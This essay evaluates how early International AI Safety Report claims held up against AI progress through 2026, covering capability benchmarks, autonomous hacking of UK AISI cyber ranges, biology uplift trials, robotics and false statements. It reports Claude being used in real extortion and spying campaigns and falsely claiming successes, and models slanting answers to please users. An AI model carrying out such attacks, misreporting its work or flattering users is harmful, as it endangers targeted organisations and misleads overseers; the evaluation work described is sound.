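The scores below come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026.

| Model | Released | Score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 121–130 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 129 | 124–131 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 137 | 133–138 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 159–166 |

GPT-4o came out four days before the interim report. In the 14 months before that, the best score had risen by less than three points, so an expert who expected slow progress in May 2024 had some recent evidence for it. Over the next two years the best score rose by almost 34 points.

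Epoch AI fits separate lines to the record-holders among models with and without built-in reasoning. Models without it improved by 6 points a year, and reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, found gains of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. It used data back to 2021, which Epoch AI considers very uncertain, but both analyses show the pace roughly doubling.

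On the older trend, the best model of November 2026 would have scored about 146, the same as o4-mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174. The newer trend predicted about 168 for that week, with 174 at the top of the 90% interval. Epoch AI had changed its statistical method a few days earlier, so the comparison is only approximate. Still, there was no sign of the slowdown that some had expected. In early 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated that they could keep expanding reasoning training at the same rate for only another year or two before running short of computing power.

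Progress was extremely rapid by the reports' own wording. The forecaster in the example who gave probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60% would score 0.26.

This verdict is best supported for mathematics and programming. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three: the index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics index. All three rely heavily on tasks that are easy to train on because a computer can check the answers. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, conditions that developers had not focused on in training. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

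The method also does not guarantee that a point near 160 on the scale represents as much ability as a point near 130. Unless the two are equal, a rise from 6 to 14 points a year does not mean that progress more than doubled.

On GPQA Diamond, the science test, the best score rose fastest between May and September 2024, from 49% to 70%. By mid-2026 Anthropic reported 94% and considered the test saturated, according to Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The later rise looks slower partly because little room was left to improve, though the error rate still fell from 30% to 6%. GPQA therefore confirms the sudden improvement in 2024 but is of little use for measuring progress in 2026.

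### Human-level reasoning and the limits of Transformers

The consensus that AI fell short of human-level reasoning was easy to illustrate in May 2024. In one of Bengio's examples, a model trained on the statement that Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany could not automatically answer who the ninth Chancellor was. A person who knows the first fact also knows the second, so models could score well on hard tests and still have strange gaps.

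Whether AI has since reached human level depends on which people and which kind of reasoning are compared. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits Epoch AI's single scale into four and adds human test-takers for comparison. By summer 2026, models had passed every group of people on scientific knowledge and reasoning, though according to the analysis this may reflect breadth of recall more than the ability to do science. On "fluid intelligence", the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, models had probably passed the average person but not experts. If the trend stays linear, they will pass the top groups in 2027 and 2028. Four of the ten runs of the statistical model settled on a different solution, which moves these dates by months to years.

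The May 2024 consensus probably held for about two years if the standard is an average person, and it still holds if it is an expert facing an unfamiliar problem.

The claim about Transformers is different because it concerns what the design can do in principle. A Transformer passes each piece of text through a fixed number of layers. If it has to answer immediately, it can combine facts only within those layers. Finding the birthplace of a composer's teacher's teacher takes three lookups, and each one after the first needs the previous result. A question that requires enough of these sequential lookups needs more layers than the model has.

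A model that writes down its intermediate answers can read them back and use all its layers again for the next step, so the length of its chain of reasoning depends on how much it writes. In the interim report, Bengio gives the example of language models that, once they reached a certain size, could add large numbers accurately if users told them to work step by step. Later progress made the theoretical limit on a single pass much less important in practice without refuting it, a possibility Bengio had left open.

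### Was o1 a breakthrough?

Some researchers in 2024 thought that larger models would never acquire causal reasoning, common sense or a flexible understanding of the world without a conceptual breakthrough. In the interim report, published 118 days before OpenAI released o1, Bengio wrote that if such a breakthrough was necessary, it "could take many years".

The main argument for calling o1 a breakthrough is its effects. On the day of its release, o1-mini scored almost 7 points higher on Epoch AI's index than the best earlier model, about as much as a year of progress at the old rate. The rate of progress then more than doubled. Developers could also now improve results by using more computation on each question, as well as in training. In the 2025 edition, Bengio refers to the "discovery" of o1 and describes a potentially more effective form of scaling.

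The methods behind o1 look much more familiar. Users had for years been telling models to think step by step. OpenAI trained o1 on its own chains of thought, reinforcing those that led to correct answers, and developers already used rewards to train chatbots. Such refinements had also produced large gains before. The interim edition reports that many techniques applied after the main training had improved benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, only four months after o1, which would be surprising if o1 had depended on an idea only OpenAI had.

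The timing doesn't establish what caused the acceleration. Epoch AI points out that developers increased inference computation, expanded reinforcement learning and introduced written reasoning within the same few months, so nobody can credit the whole acceleration to one of them. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1, but that date comes from a line fitted to uncertain early data. The same analysis dates the acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024, just after o1.

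On balance, o1 looks like a refinement with effects as large as a breakthrough's. Bengio's sentence is not false in either case. If o1 was a breakthrough, "could take many years" was poor guidance, but it allowed for a shorter wait. If o1 was a refinement, the sentence's condition never applied, because developers got these gains without a breakthrough.

The interim report did identify the right line of research. Bengio wrote that many researchers were trying to give models slower, more deliberate reasoning, and that progress on this could matter for managing risks within years. But the chapter focused on whether scaling and refining existing methods would be enough or whether progress needed an unpredictable breakthrough. A reader who sided with the sceptics would have expected a long wait, with little reason to think a modest change in training could double the pace by the autumn.

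Bengio repeated the sentence about "many years" in the 2025 edition, when o1 was already public. That choice can be defended because the sceptics' list included an understanding of the physical world, while o1's gains came in mathematics, science questions and programming. Those gains showed little about whether a model could predict what happens when someone pulls a plate from the bottom of a stack.

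## Hacking and biology, where the reports said evidence was lacking

The early editions list things that AI could not do in mathematics and programming. For hacking and biological weapons, the interim report mainly concludes that nobody had yet shown AI to be capable of serious harm. An official can easily misread that as a finding that AI was harmless, which would need much more evidence.

### What a lack of evidence is worth

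Suppose an official thinks there is an even chance that AI can perform some dangerous task, and then learns that no study has found that it can. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(no finding if AI can) / P(no finding if AI cannot)

If nobody has run a study, both probabilities are 1 and the odds stay the same. If researchers ran a test that detects the ability nine times out of ten and never gives a false alarm, and they found nothing, the fraction is 0.1 and the chance drops from 50% to about 9%. If the test detects the ability only one time in five, the same result lowers the chance only to about 44%. "There is no evidence that AI can do this" would be true in all three cases.

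People confuse these cases partly because in daily life somebody has usually looked for evidence. A tenant who sees no evidence of mice, for example, has lived in the flat for months. Summaries add to the confusion because they tend to leave out how thorough the search was.

The interim report's summary on hacking mentions only the lack of "substantial evidence". In the chapter it summarizes, Bengio explains that researchers had let models attack computer systems. The models could do basic exercises, such as breaking into a highly insecure website, but "despite consistent research efforts", they appeared unable to carry out tasks that involved many steps and longer planning. These repeated failures are evidence that the models couldn't do such tasks, at least under the conditions researchers tried, so the chapter supports a stronger claim than the summary makes.

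The summary also dropped a qualification. In the chapter, the missing evidence concerns sophisticated tasks "which could tip the balance" towards attackers. Without those words, the summary's statement is about what AI can do rather than whether it gives attackers an advantage over defenders.

The wording on biology errs in the other direction. Few studies existed, their results were mixed, and none had examined whether AI helps people with practical laboratory work. Yet the report concludes, in the box at the start of the chapter, that AI systems for biological uses "do not present a clear current threat". The word "clear" makes this defensible, but a busy reader will probably remember it as a finding of no threat. The report is more careful about chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, where it states that there was too little research to assess the risks and does not assess them.

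### Hacking before 2026

By January 2025 the evidence on hacking had changed. In the 2025 edition, Bengio writes that AI can do cybersecurity tasks of low and medium complexity and that the risks are growing but limited. On a test drawn from a US government competition, OpenAI's o1 detected 79% of the vulnerabilities, or exploitable flaws, compared with 21% for GPT-4o. In another set of exercises, models working without guidance failed every one that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes. Bengio also writes that no published system had yet broken into a real network by itself. Breaking into a network is harder than finding flaws in code, because the attacker starts with little knowledge of the target and one wrong character can ruin an attempt.

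Evidence from real attacks came later that year. In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. On 13 November it described a spying campaign in which attackers targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state and estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the work, with people making a few important decisions.

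Outsiders could not check that estimate, and a company that sells AI has some reason to make its model look powerful. But the disclosure was embarrassing, and Anthropic admitted that Claude had sometimes claimed successes it had not achieved. Even if the true share was well below 80%, it was no longer accurate to say there was no substantial evidence.

### The UK's simulated networks

Controlled tests show more precisely what a model can do alone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and has AI agents try to take them over. One range, The Last Ones, is a small, weakly defended network. An attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

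In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on Cooling Tower, another range, which focuses on industrial equipment. Within about a month, a newer version solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten, as Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

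AISI could not tell from the April result whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system, because the range had no active defenders and did not penalize models for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI built harder ranges to find out.

The hardest of these, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional research company, with stronger security and no planted way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models had taken over the network in every completed run, without human help. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026), AISI had expected the range to hold out "for a lot longer".

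GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time, so the real rate under these conditions is probably higher. The median time was 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, so the five hours in the headlines must describe one of the faster runs. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

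The conditions of the test limit what follows from it.

| Condition | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's safeguards were off | Whether the public versions would refuse, or OpenAI would block the user |
| No people or AI systems responded to the attack | Whether a security team would have noticed and stopped it |
| A setup error gave the models extra starting access | Whether they could have broken in from outside |
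| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | How they would do against an ordinary company |

The most important limit is probably the absence of a security team. Half the GPT-6.2 Astra runs took 15 hours or more, so a team would have had a long time to spot the attack. The models did get past some automated defences, but AISI had switched off other protections that did not work well in the simulation. The setup error matters less for the interim report's claim about planning. It let the models skip the initial break-in, but they still had to work out the rest of the attack, and AISI reports that they did original security research along the way.

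Zorz also says the test may understate the danger, because better software around the models, a bigger budget or a human partner could all improve the results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, and most of the incidents disclosed so far involved that kind of help.

A separate evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that the model was far better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges, compared with 14% for Sol, and 39% on hard ones, compared with 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

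OpenAI rated o1 as low risk for hacking in 2024 and both Astra models as "Critical" in 2026. AISI considers the "Critical" rating consistent with its own results. OpenAI revised its scale between the two ratings, so they are not strictly comparable, but no plausible revision could explain the whole difference.

### Attackers against defenders

AI can now automate sophisticated attacks, but it also helps defenders. It is still unclear which side gains more, a qualification that the interim report's summary left out.

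Epoch AI cites sceptics who argue that the danger is exaggerated, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and its release did not lead to a catastrophe. This is another argument from missing evidence. A catastrophe requires a capable model, but also an attacker who wants to cause one, safeguards that fail and defenders who react too slowly. Its absence is therefore weak evidence about what the model can do. It is better evidence about the balance between attackers and defenders, although a few months without a catastrophe are too few to settle that question either.

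Figures on software flaws are ambiguous too. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports more than 100,000 new vulnerabilities by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, but the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

Even with a flat share, the number of exploited flaws grows as the total does: 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400 flaws, about twice as many as the same share of the 2025 total. If the figures are right, attackers are exploiting more flaws than before. But defenders may account for much of the surge, since people often report a flaw so that somebody can fix it. Attackers may also not have had time to exploit the newest flaws, in which case the share will rise.

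In the 2025 edition, Bengio identified two conditions under which AI would favour attackers. One was that AI automates tasks needed for attack but not the matching defences. This does not hold for finding flaws, which both sides can use AI to do, but it may hold for repairs, which often depend on busy people who must test each change before installing it. Anthropic's Glasswing project aims to find and fix flaws in important software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) describes a critical review by VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the project's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. The repair rate was therefore about 4%, though some of the reports were presumably recent.

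Bengio's other condition was that attackers have the best AI and some defenders do not. Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by withholding Mythos Preview from general release while Glasswing participants used it for defence. That head start helps only if defenders finish their repairs before attackers get a comparable model.

### Biology before the laboratory trials

The early evidence on biology came mostly from written plans. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews two experiments that preceded the interim report. OpenAI tested 100 people and found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild, statistically insignificant advantage over the internet alone. RAND, a US research organisation, had teams plan attacks with and without AI and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. On this evidence, Bengio was right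 that there was no clear sign that AI helped more than the internet did. He also noted that a plan is not enough, because making a biological weapon has historically required hands-on skill.

By the 2025 edition, the written plans had improved. Evaluators preferred o1's plans to those of experts with doctorates 72% of the time, and OpenAI raised its rating of biological risk from low to medium based on the help o1 could give experts. OpenAI had not tested whether o1 was useful to novices, and Bengio pointed out that nobody had released a test of novices doing laboratory work under AI guidance.

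Before May 2025, companies had treated the lack of proof that AI helped people make biological weapons as a reason to release models without stricter safeguards against biological misuse. That month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with such safeguards, and in July OpenAI did the same for its ChatGPT agent. Each company said it could no longer rule out that its model could help a novice make a biological weapon, though neither claimed to have shown this.

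Models' below-expert benchmark scores had helped companies argue that the risk was low. That argument became hard to defend once models outscored experts. METR (2026) notes that early in 2025 OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Companies then needed to know whether such knowledge would help an untrained person in a laboratory.

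### Do novices do better with AI?

The research group Active Site tested this with a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, who worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers let 77 of them use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

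Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three central tasks. With so few successes, two more in the AI group would have put it ahead. Novices in both groups did much worse than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, while experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

This result is some evidence that AI does not help, and the researchers' own calculations show how much. If AI really doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would detect it only 36% of the time and miss it 64% of the time. If AI made no difference, the trial would find nothing about 95% of the time. An official who started with even odds between those two possibilities should now put the chance of a doubling at about 40%:

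0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95) ≈ 0.40

The trial would detect a tripling of the odds 73% of the time, and the same calculation for an effect of that size gives about 22%. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect but poor evidence against a moderate one.

Other results point to a moderate benefit. When Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.6. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes this as a positive trend that was not statistically significant.

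Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show what to do with one's hands. Those with AI lost some confidence in it between the second and eighth weeks, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

AI helps novices much more with work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* covers eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity, some of which participants had up to 13 hours to complete. Chan and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They conclude from the research as a whole that AI helps mainly with digital tasks, and that the need for physical skill remains a substantial barrier.

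Chan and colleagues also cite an analysis that disputes this, arguing that people exaggerate the importance of hands-on skill and that current models can give accurate guidance through a difficult laboratory procedure. Accurate guidance would not contradict the trial, because it helps only people who ask the right questions and can follow the answers. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, although doing so might have helped them find mistakes. More skilled users could do better, but in the one task where the researchers could compare them, heavy users of AI did no better than light users.

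The trial led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat, according to METR. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters moved closer to agreement after seeing the results and one another's estimates. They also predicted that if a later trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would only double, so they evidently expected other obstacles to remain.

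### Why the claim about hacking went out of date first

An AI agent can carry out a cyberattack by itself and, as in mathematics and programming, can check immediately whether each step has worked. In a laboratory, the model has to rely on a person who may misunderstand the instructions or spoil a sample, and it may take days to learn whether a step has worked.

Hacking is also much cheaper to test than biology. The biology trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR. That would pay for about 11,000 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy at the median cost, not counting the cost of building the range. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and the results appeared six months after it ended. METR suggests running such trials every six months. At the latest doubling rate, the time horizon of AI agents on software tasks would roughly triple between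 trials.

Real attacks also provide evidence on hacking, since they happen constantly and AI companies can sometimes see them on their own services. Biological attacks are extremely rare, and treaties and secrecy restrict the research that could provide evidence instead. A large increase in AI's ability to help with biological weapons could therefore go unnoticed for longer than a similar increase in its ability to help with hacking.

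Slow testing explains only part of the difference. Tests in digital biology, which were easier to run, found a large benefit, while the largest laboratory trial, which used models from the previous year, found little. This suggests that physical work is a real obstacle as well as being slow to measure. Nobody has published a laboratory trial of the same size with the models of late 2026, so it is unclear how much of the obstacle remains.

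| Statement | Published | Overtaken | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No substantial evidence that AI can automate sophisticated cyber tasks | 17 May 2024 | 13 November 2025, Anthropic's disclosure | 545 days |
| Models appear unable to do multi-step cyber tasks that need longer planning | 17 May 2024 | April 2026, The Last Ones | About 23 months |
| The same statement, for a hardened network | 17 May 2024 | 1 December 2026, Zero Energy | 928 days |
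| No substantial evidence that AI tips the balance towards attackers | 17 May 2024 | Not by 5 December 2026 | At least 932 days |
| No clear evidence that AI helps malicious actors obtain pathogens better than the internet does | 17 May 2024 | Not by 5 December 2026 | At least 932 days |
| No published system has broken into a real network by itself | 29 January 2025 | 13 November 2025, if a few human decisions are allowed | 288 days |
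| No public test of novices doing laboratory work with AI | 29 January 2025 | 18 February 2026, first large trial | 385 days |

The last row shows how a statement about missing evidence can go out of date without any sign that AI has become more dangerous. Researchers ran the missing test, and its main result was slightly reassuring. Pilot studies with ten people or fewer had come out earlier, so the statement would have gone out of date sooner if we counted those as enough evidence.

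The 2025 edition prepared readers better than the interim report did on both subjects. In it, Bengio warned that rapid progress made it difficult to rule out large-scale risks from hacking in the near term and from biology in near-future models. Less than four months later, Anthropic gave much the same reason for its new safeguards. The interim report also warned that future biological threats were "hard to rule out", but its summary gave readers little reason to expect AI to take over simulated company networks within two years.

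## Household robots and false statements

AI has helped novices less in the laboratory than at the computer, partly because laboratory work, like housework, takes manual skill. Housework and avoiding false statements are the only two tasks that appear in both early lists of things AI could not do. AI has not mastered either, so scoring them helps avoid judging the reports only by the claims that failed.

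### Why robots lagged behind

In the interim report, Bengio gives two reasons why AI was poor at controlling robots. The first was a shortage of data. Language models learn from trillions of words that people had already put online, but nobody had built a similar collection of the motor commands that make a hand pick up a cup. The second was the difficulty of connecting models to motor control. A robot needs a steady stream of precise commands to many joints, but a language model produces text piece by piece, and a glass can fall before the model has processed the next camera image.

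In the 2025 edition, Bengio repeats both reasons but is more hopeful about the data. He describes three ways to train robots with fewer recordings of robots. Some researchers had trained a model on many captioned videos and then on a small set labelled with robot commands. Others had used an existing model to turn videos of people into plans for a robot, and still others had let a model work out the actions in videos by itself. Bengio concludes that such methods "will soon open up the data bottleneck".

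The same chapter also overstates the limit when it says that AI systems "cannot yet themselves control physical robots or machines". The next paragraph mentions RT-2-X, a Google model that generates robot actions, though crudely. The paragraph then makes the narrower claim that AI could not control robots well enough for many useful tasks, which fits the evidence of the time.

### A slow year and a fast autumn

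"Soon" turned out to be more than a year and a half. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the share of tasks in five robot-control benchmarks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose only from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then reached 43% in the next three months. Playground also reports a ninefold gain in "relative capabilities" over those three months, but this measures the odds of outperforming an older robot model, not the number of chores robots can do.

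Playground credits the jump to GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, general language models that now rank above every system built specially for robots. Bengio was right to expect progress, but he expected it to come from better ways of training robot models and so probably missed its main source. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected the earlier GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. The fifth attempt was very good. If OpenAI did not train Astra heavily on robot data, spatial reasoning learned elsewhere can make up for some of the shortage of that data.

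Paintings are hard to score. The company XDOF runs a stricter test, in which models control two-armed robots on 16 tasks and attempt each task 30 times. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), the success rate rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The newer model also spread out a T-shirt, which no AI had done in 143 earlier attempts.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) covers a wider range of household jobs, but in simulation. Each model controls a virtual humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. The model practises each of ten tasks five times, keeps only the notes and code it has written, and then attempts the task in ten new rooms. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, ahead of Fable 5.2 with 43.

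Astra's 61 successes overstate how well it did housework. Thirty came from tasks it never failed: playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting parts on a conveyor. Another ten presumably came from walking to a goal, which every model did every time. That leaves at most 21 successes in 50 attempts at the five ordinary chores, which were shelving a box, loading a dishwasher, loading a washing machine, making pour-over coffee and watering plants. No model got any laundry into the washing machine.

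The best figure of 2026 comes from a factory. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a new Google DeepMind vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. A humanoid robot running the model picked metal brackets from bins and packed them in order on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, with 96% success. This was a proof of concept, and 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that the company did not disclose how many attempts the robot made or how long they took, so the 96% could reflect 25 attempts or 1,000.

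Household-type tasks went less well.

| Task | AI | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a toolbox lid | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging mug | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 75% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 52% |
| Tying a rubbish bag | Gemini Robotics 2 | 44% |
| Putting a dish in a dishwasher (simulated) | All models tested | 6% |
| Loading all the laundry (simulated) | All models tested | 0% |

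The first three figures come from 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), the fourth from humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, and the last two from Artificial Analysis. The figures are hard to compare. For example, Gemini Robotics 2 had already scored 32% on a dustpan task, but Google's baseline for the dustpan task in the newer test was 0%. The two tests must have differed in the hands, the setting or the model used as the baseline.

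### What would count as useful housework

Neither edition defines "useful". Completing one chore once in an unfamiliar kitchen would be a weak test of usefulness. A household deciding whether to buy a robot needs to know how often the robot fails, how serious its failures are, and how much time and money each chore takes.

Even a 96% success rate may not be enough. If a robot loads 20 dishes and handles each one correctly 96% of the time, the chance of a whole load without a mistake is 0.96²⁰, or about 44%. That is tolerable if a mistake leaves a plate on the counter and the robot can try again, but not if the plate breaks. Retrying helps much more with socks than with glassware, so a success rate that is high enough for laundry can be too low for washing up.

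Playground forecasts that if progress continues as fast as it has since September 2026, the best system will complete 90% of the hardest jobs on one test with real robots by late 2027. Each job would take minutes and cost about $12, which is more than most families would pay to have a dishwasher loaded.

A fair trial would also need to count how often a person controls the robot remotely. If a robot completes 95% of its chores but a remote operator takes over in half of them, the customer may be satisfied, but the AI has done at most half the chores alone. Google's figures come from laboratories and a factory, XDOF's from fixed workstations and Artificial Analysis's from a simulation, so none of them shows how a robot would perform alone in a home with children, pets and a different mess every day.

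The report's claim about what AI cannot do covers "useful robotic tasks" and gives housework only as an example. Packing car parts on a production line is useful, so on a loose reading the claim was out of date by November 2026, though it still holds for housework.

### How to measure false statements

The wording of the other surviving claim has changed twice. The May 2024 edition said AI could not "reliably" avoid false statements, the January 2025 edition said it could not do so "consistently", and the 2026 edition says it cannot do so "with very high reliability". A model that is right 99% of the time might count as reliable, but perhaps not as having very high reliability. No edition gives a threshold, so the claim may have survived partly because the standard rose.

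The simplest way to measure factual error is a test of short questions with one undisputed answer each, such as the year a bridge opened. A grader marks every response as right, wrong or declined, meaning that the model said it did not know. The ranking then depends on what the grader does with the last two groups. Here are two imaginary models that each answer 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
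|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 45 | 5 | 5 |
| Model B | 45 | 10 | 45 | 35 |

Model A scores higher than Model B on accuracy, the figure usually highlighted, but it makes more than four times as many false statements. If a point is subtracted for each wrong answer, Model B scores much higher.

The size of the penalty determines when guessing pays. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs k points and declining earns nothing, a model that has probability p of being right can expect

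p − k(1 − p)

points from answering. This is positive only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). With no penalty, any guess is worth making. With a penalty of 1 point the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 9 points only if it is more than 90% sure. A grader can get a similar effect by giving partial credit for declining.

Penalties for false statements can also mislead when used alone, because a model that declines every question avoids every penalty but is useless. A good test has to report how often the model answers and how often its answers are wrong.

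Longer texts are harder to grade because a checker has to split them into separate statements and look up each one. They are also more likely to contain an error. If 1% of a model's statements are false and the errors are independent, about 40% of its answers with 50 statements will contain at least one false statement.

### Why models guess

A language model first learns to predict text, and it learns the form of a fact much more easily than the fact itself. It sees millions of citations, so it learns that they have surnames, a year and a plausible title. It may have seen the citation a user wants only once, or never, but it can still produce something in the right form. Both early editions describe models that invent citations, biographies and facts in this way.

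Later training can make this worse. Most well-known benchmarks, including the multiple-choice tests MMLU and GPQA Diamond, give no points for declining to answer. A blind guess among four options earns a quarter of a point on average, so a developer that wants a high score has no reason to teach its model to admit ignorance. The 2025 International AI Safety Report also notes that models tend to slant their answers according to how a user interacts with them. This is a separate source of error, because a model may have learned the right answer and still give the one the user seems to want.

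Models make fewer mistakes than they did. On GPQA Diamond, the lowest error rate fell from about half to 6% in two years. But that test is multiple choice, which is easier than writing a correct paragraph unaided. For free text, the early editions state that models "commonly" make false statements, while the 2026 edition states only that even strong systems "may" do so. The 2026 edition also reports that current techniques reduce failures, but not enough for many high-stakes settings.

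The newest models still have this problem. In October 2026, OpenAI withdrew three of 722 mathematics papers. That is a low rate, but it counts only the papers in which somebody had found a fatal mistake by then.

### Can anybody avoid them consistently?

People, including experts writing about their own subjects, often make false statements. If "consistently" avoiding false statements means never making one, no person meets the standard, and a policymaker would learn almost nothing about AI from the claim that models do not meet it. Later evidence also could not show that the claim was out of date, since no finite test can show that a model will never be wrong.

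The claim becomes testable if it is read as a comparison with people. Researchers could ask a model and careful professionals with access to reference works the same questions, let both decline to answer, and compare their errors. The questions would have to resemble those people really ask, including obscure and badly worded ones.

Even a model that matches people's error rate might not be good enough. A person who doesn't know a source will usually say so and rarely invents one with page numbers, so readers have little practice spotting such mistakes. One model also serves an enormous number of people. If it gave a billion answers a day and one in a thousand was false, it could mislead a million people daily, many of them in the same way. An official may therefore reasonably hold a model to a higher standard than a doctor or a librarian.

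| Reading of the claim | Overtaken | Lifespan in the interim report | Lifespan in the 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI cannot do any useful robotic task outside a laboratory | 10 November 2026 at the latest, car-parts test | At most 907 days | At most 650 days |
| AI cannot dependably do ordinary housework | Not by 5 December 2026 | At least 932 days | At least 675 days |
| AI cannot avoid false statements with very high reliability | Not by 5 December 2026 | At least 932 days | At least 675 days |

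### Is checking the difference?

The 2026 edition calls AI's abilities "jagged" because the same system can do very well on hard tests and fail at basic tasks. A popular explanation is that AI improves fastest where a computer can easily check the result. A proof checker or a set of software tests can check an attempt almost at once, so a developer can let a model try millions of times and reinforce what works.

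Housework is very different. XDOF needs six workstations to complete 480 trials a day, and people label the grasping errors and collisions. At that rate, a million trials would take almost six years. Checking factual statements in bulk also takes a lot of work, because someone has to find a trustworthy source for each one, and sources disagree.

Feedback during a task also matters. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated test in which researchers stopped telling the model how far each movement had missed its target, the kind of information a programming agent gets automatically from error messages. Success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average time per task rose from 32.5 to 58 minutes.

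But the explanation fits some cases badly. In Artificial Analysis's simulation, a computer can check whether a dish is in the rack as easily as whether the robot has played the right melody, yet Astra played every melody and hardly any model racked a dish. The benchmark is new, and easy checking may help only once developers use it in training. That may explain the low scores, but not why some equally checkable tasks are so much harder than others. Soft cloth and awkward grips seem difficult in themselves.

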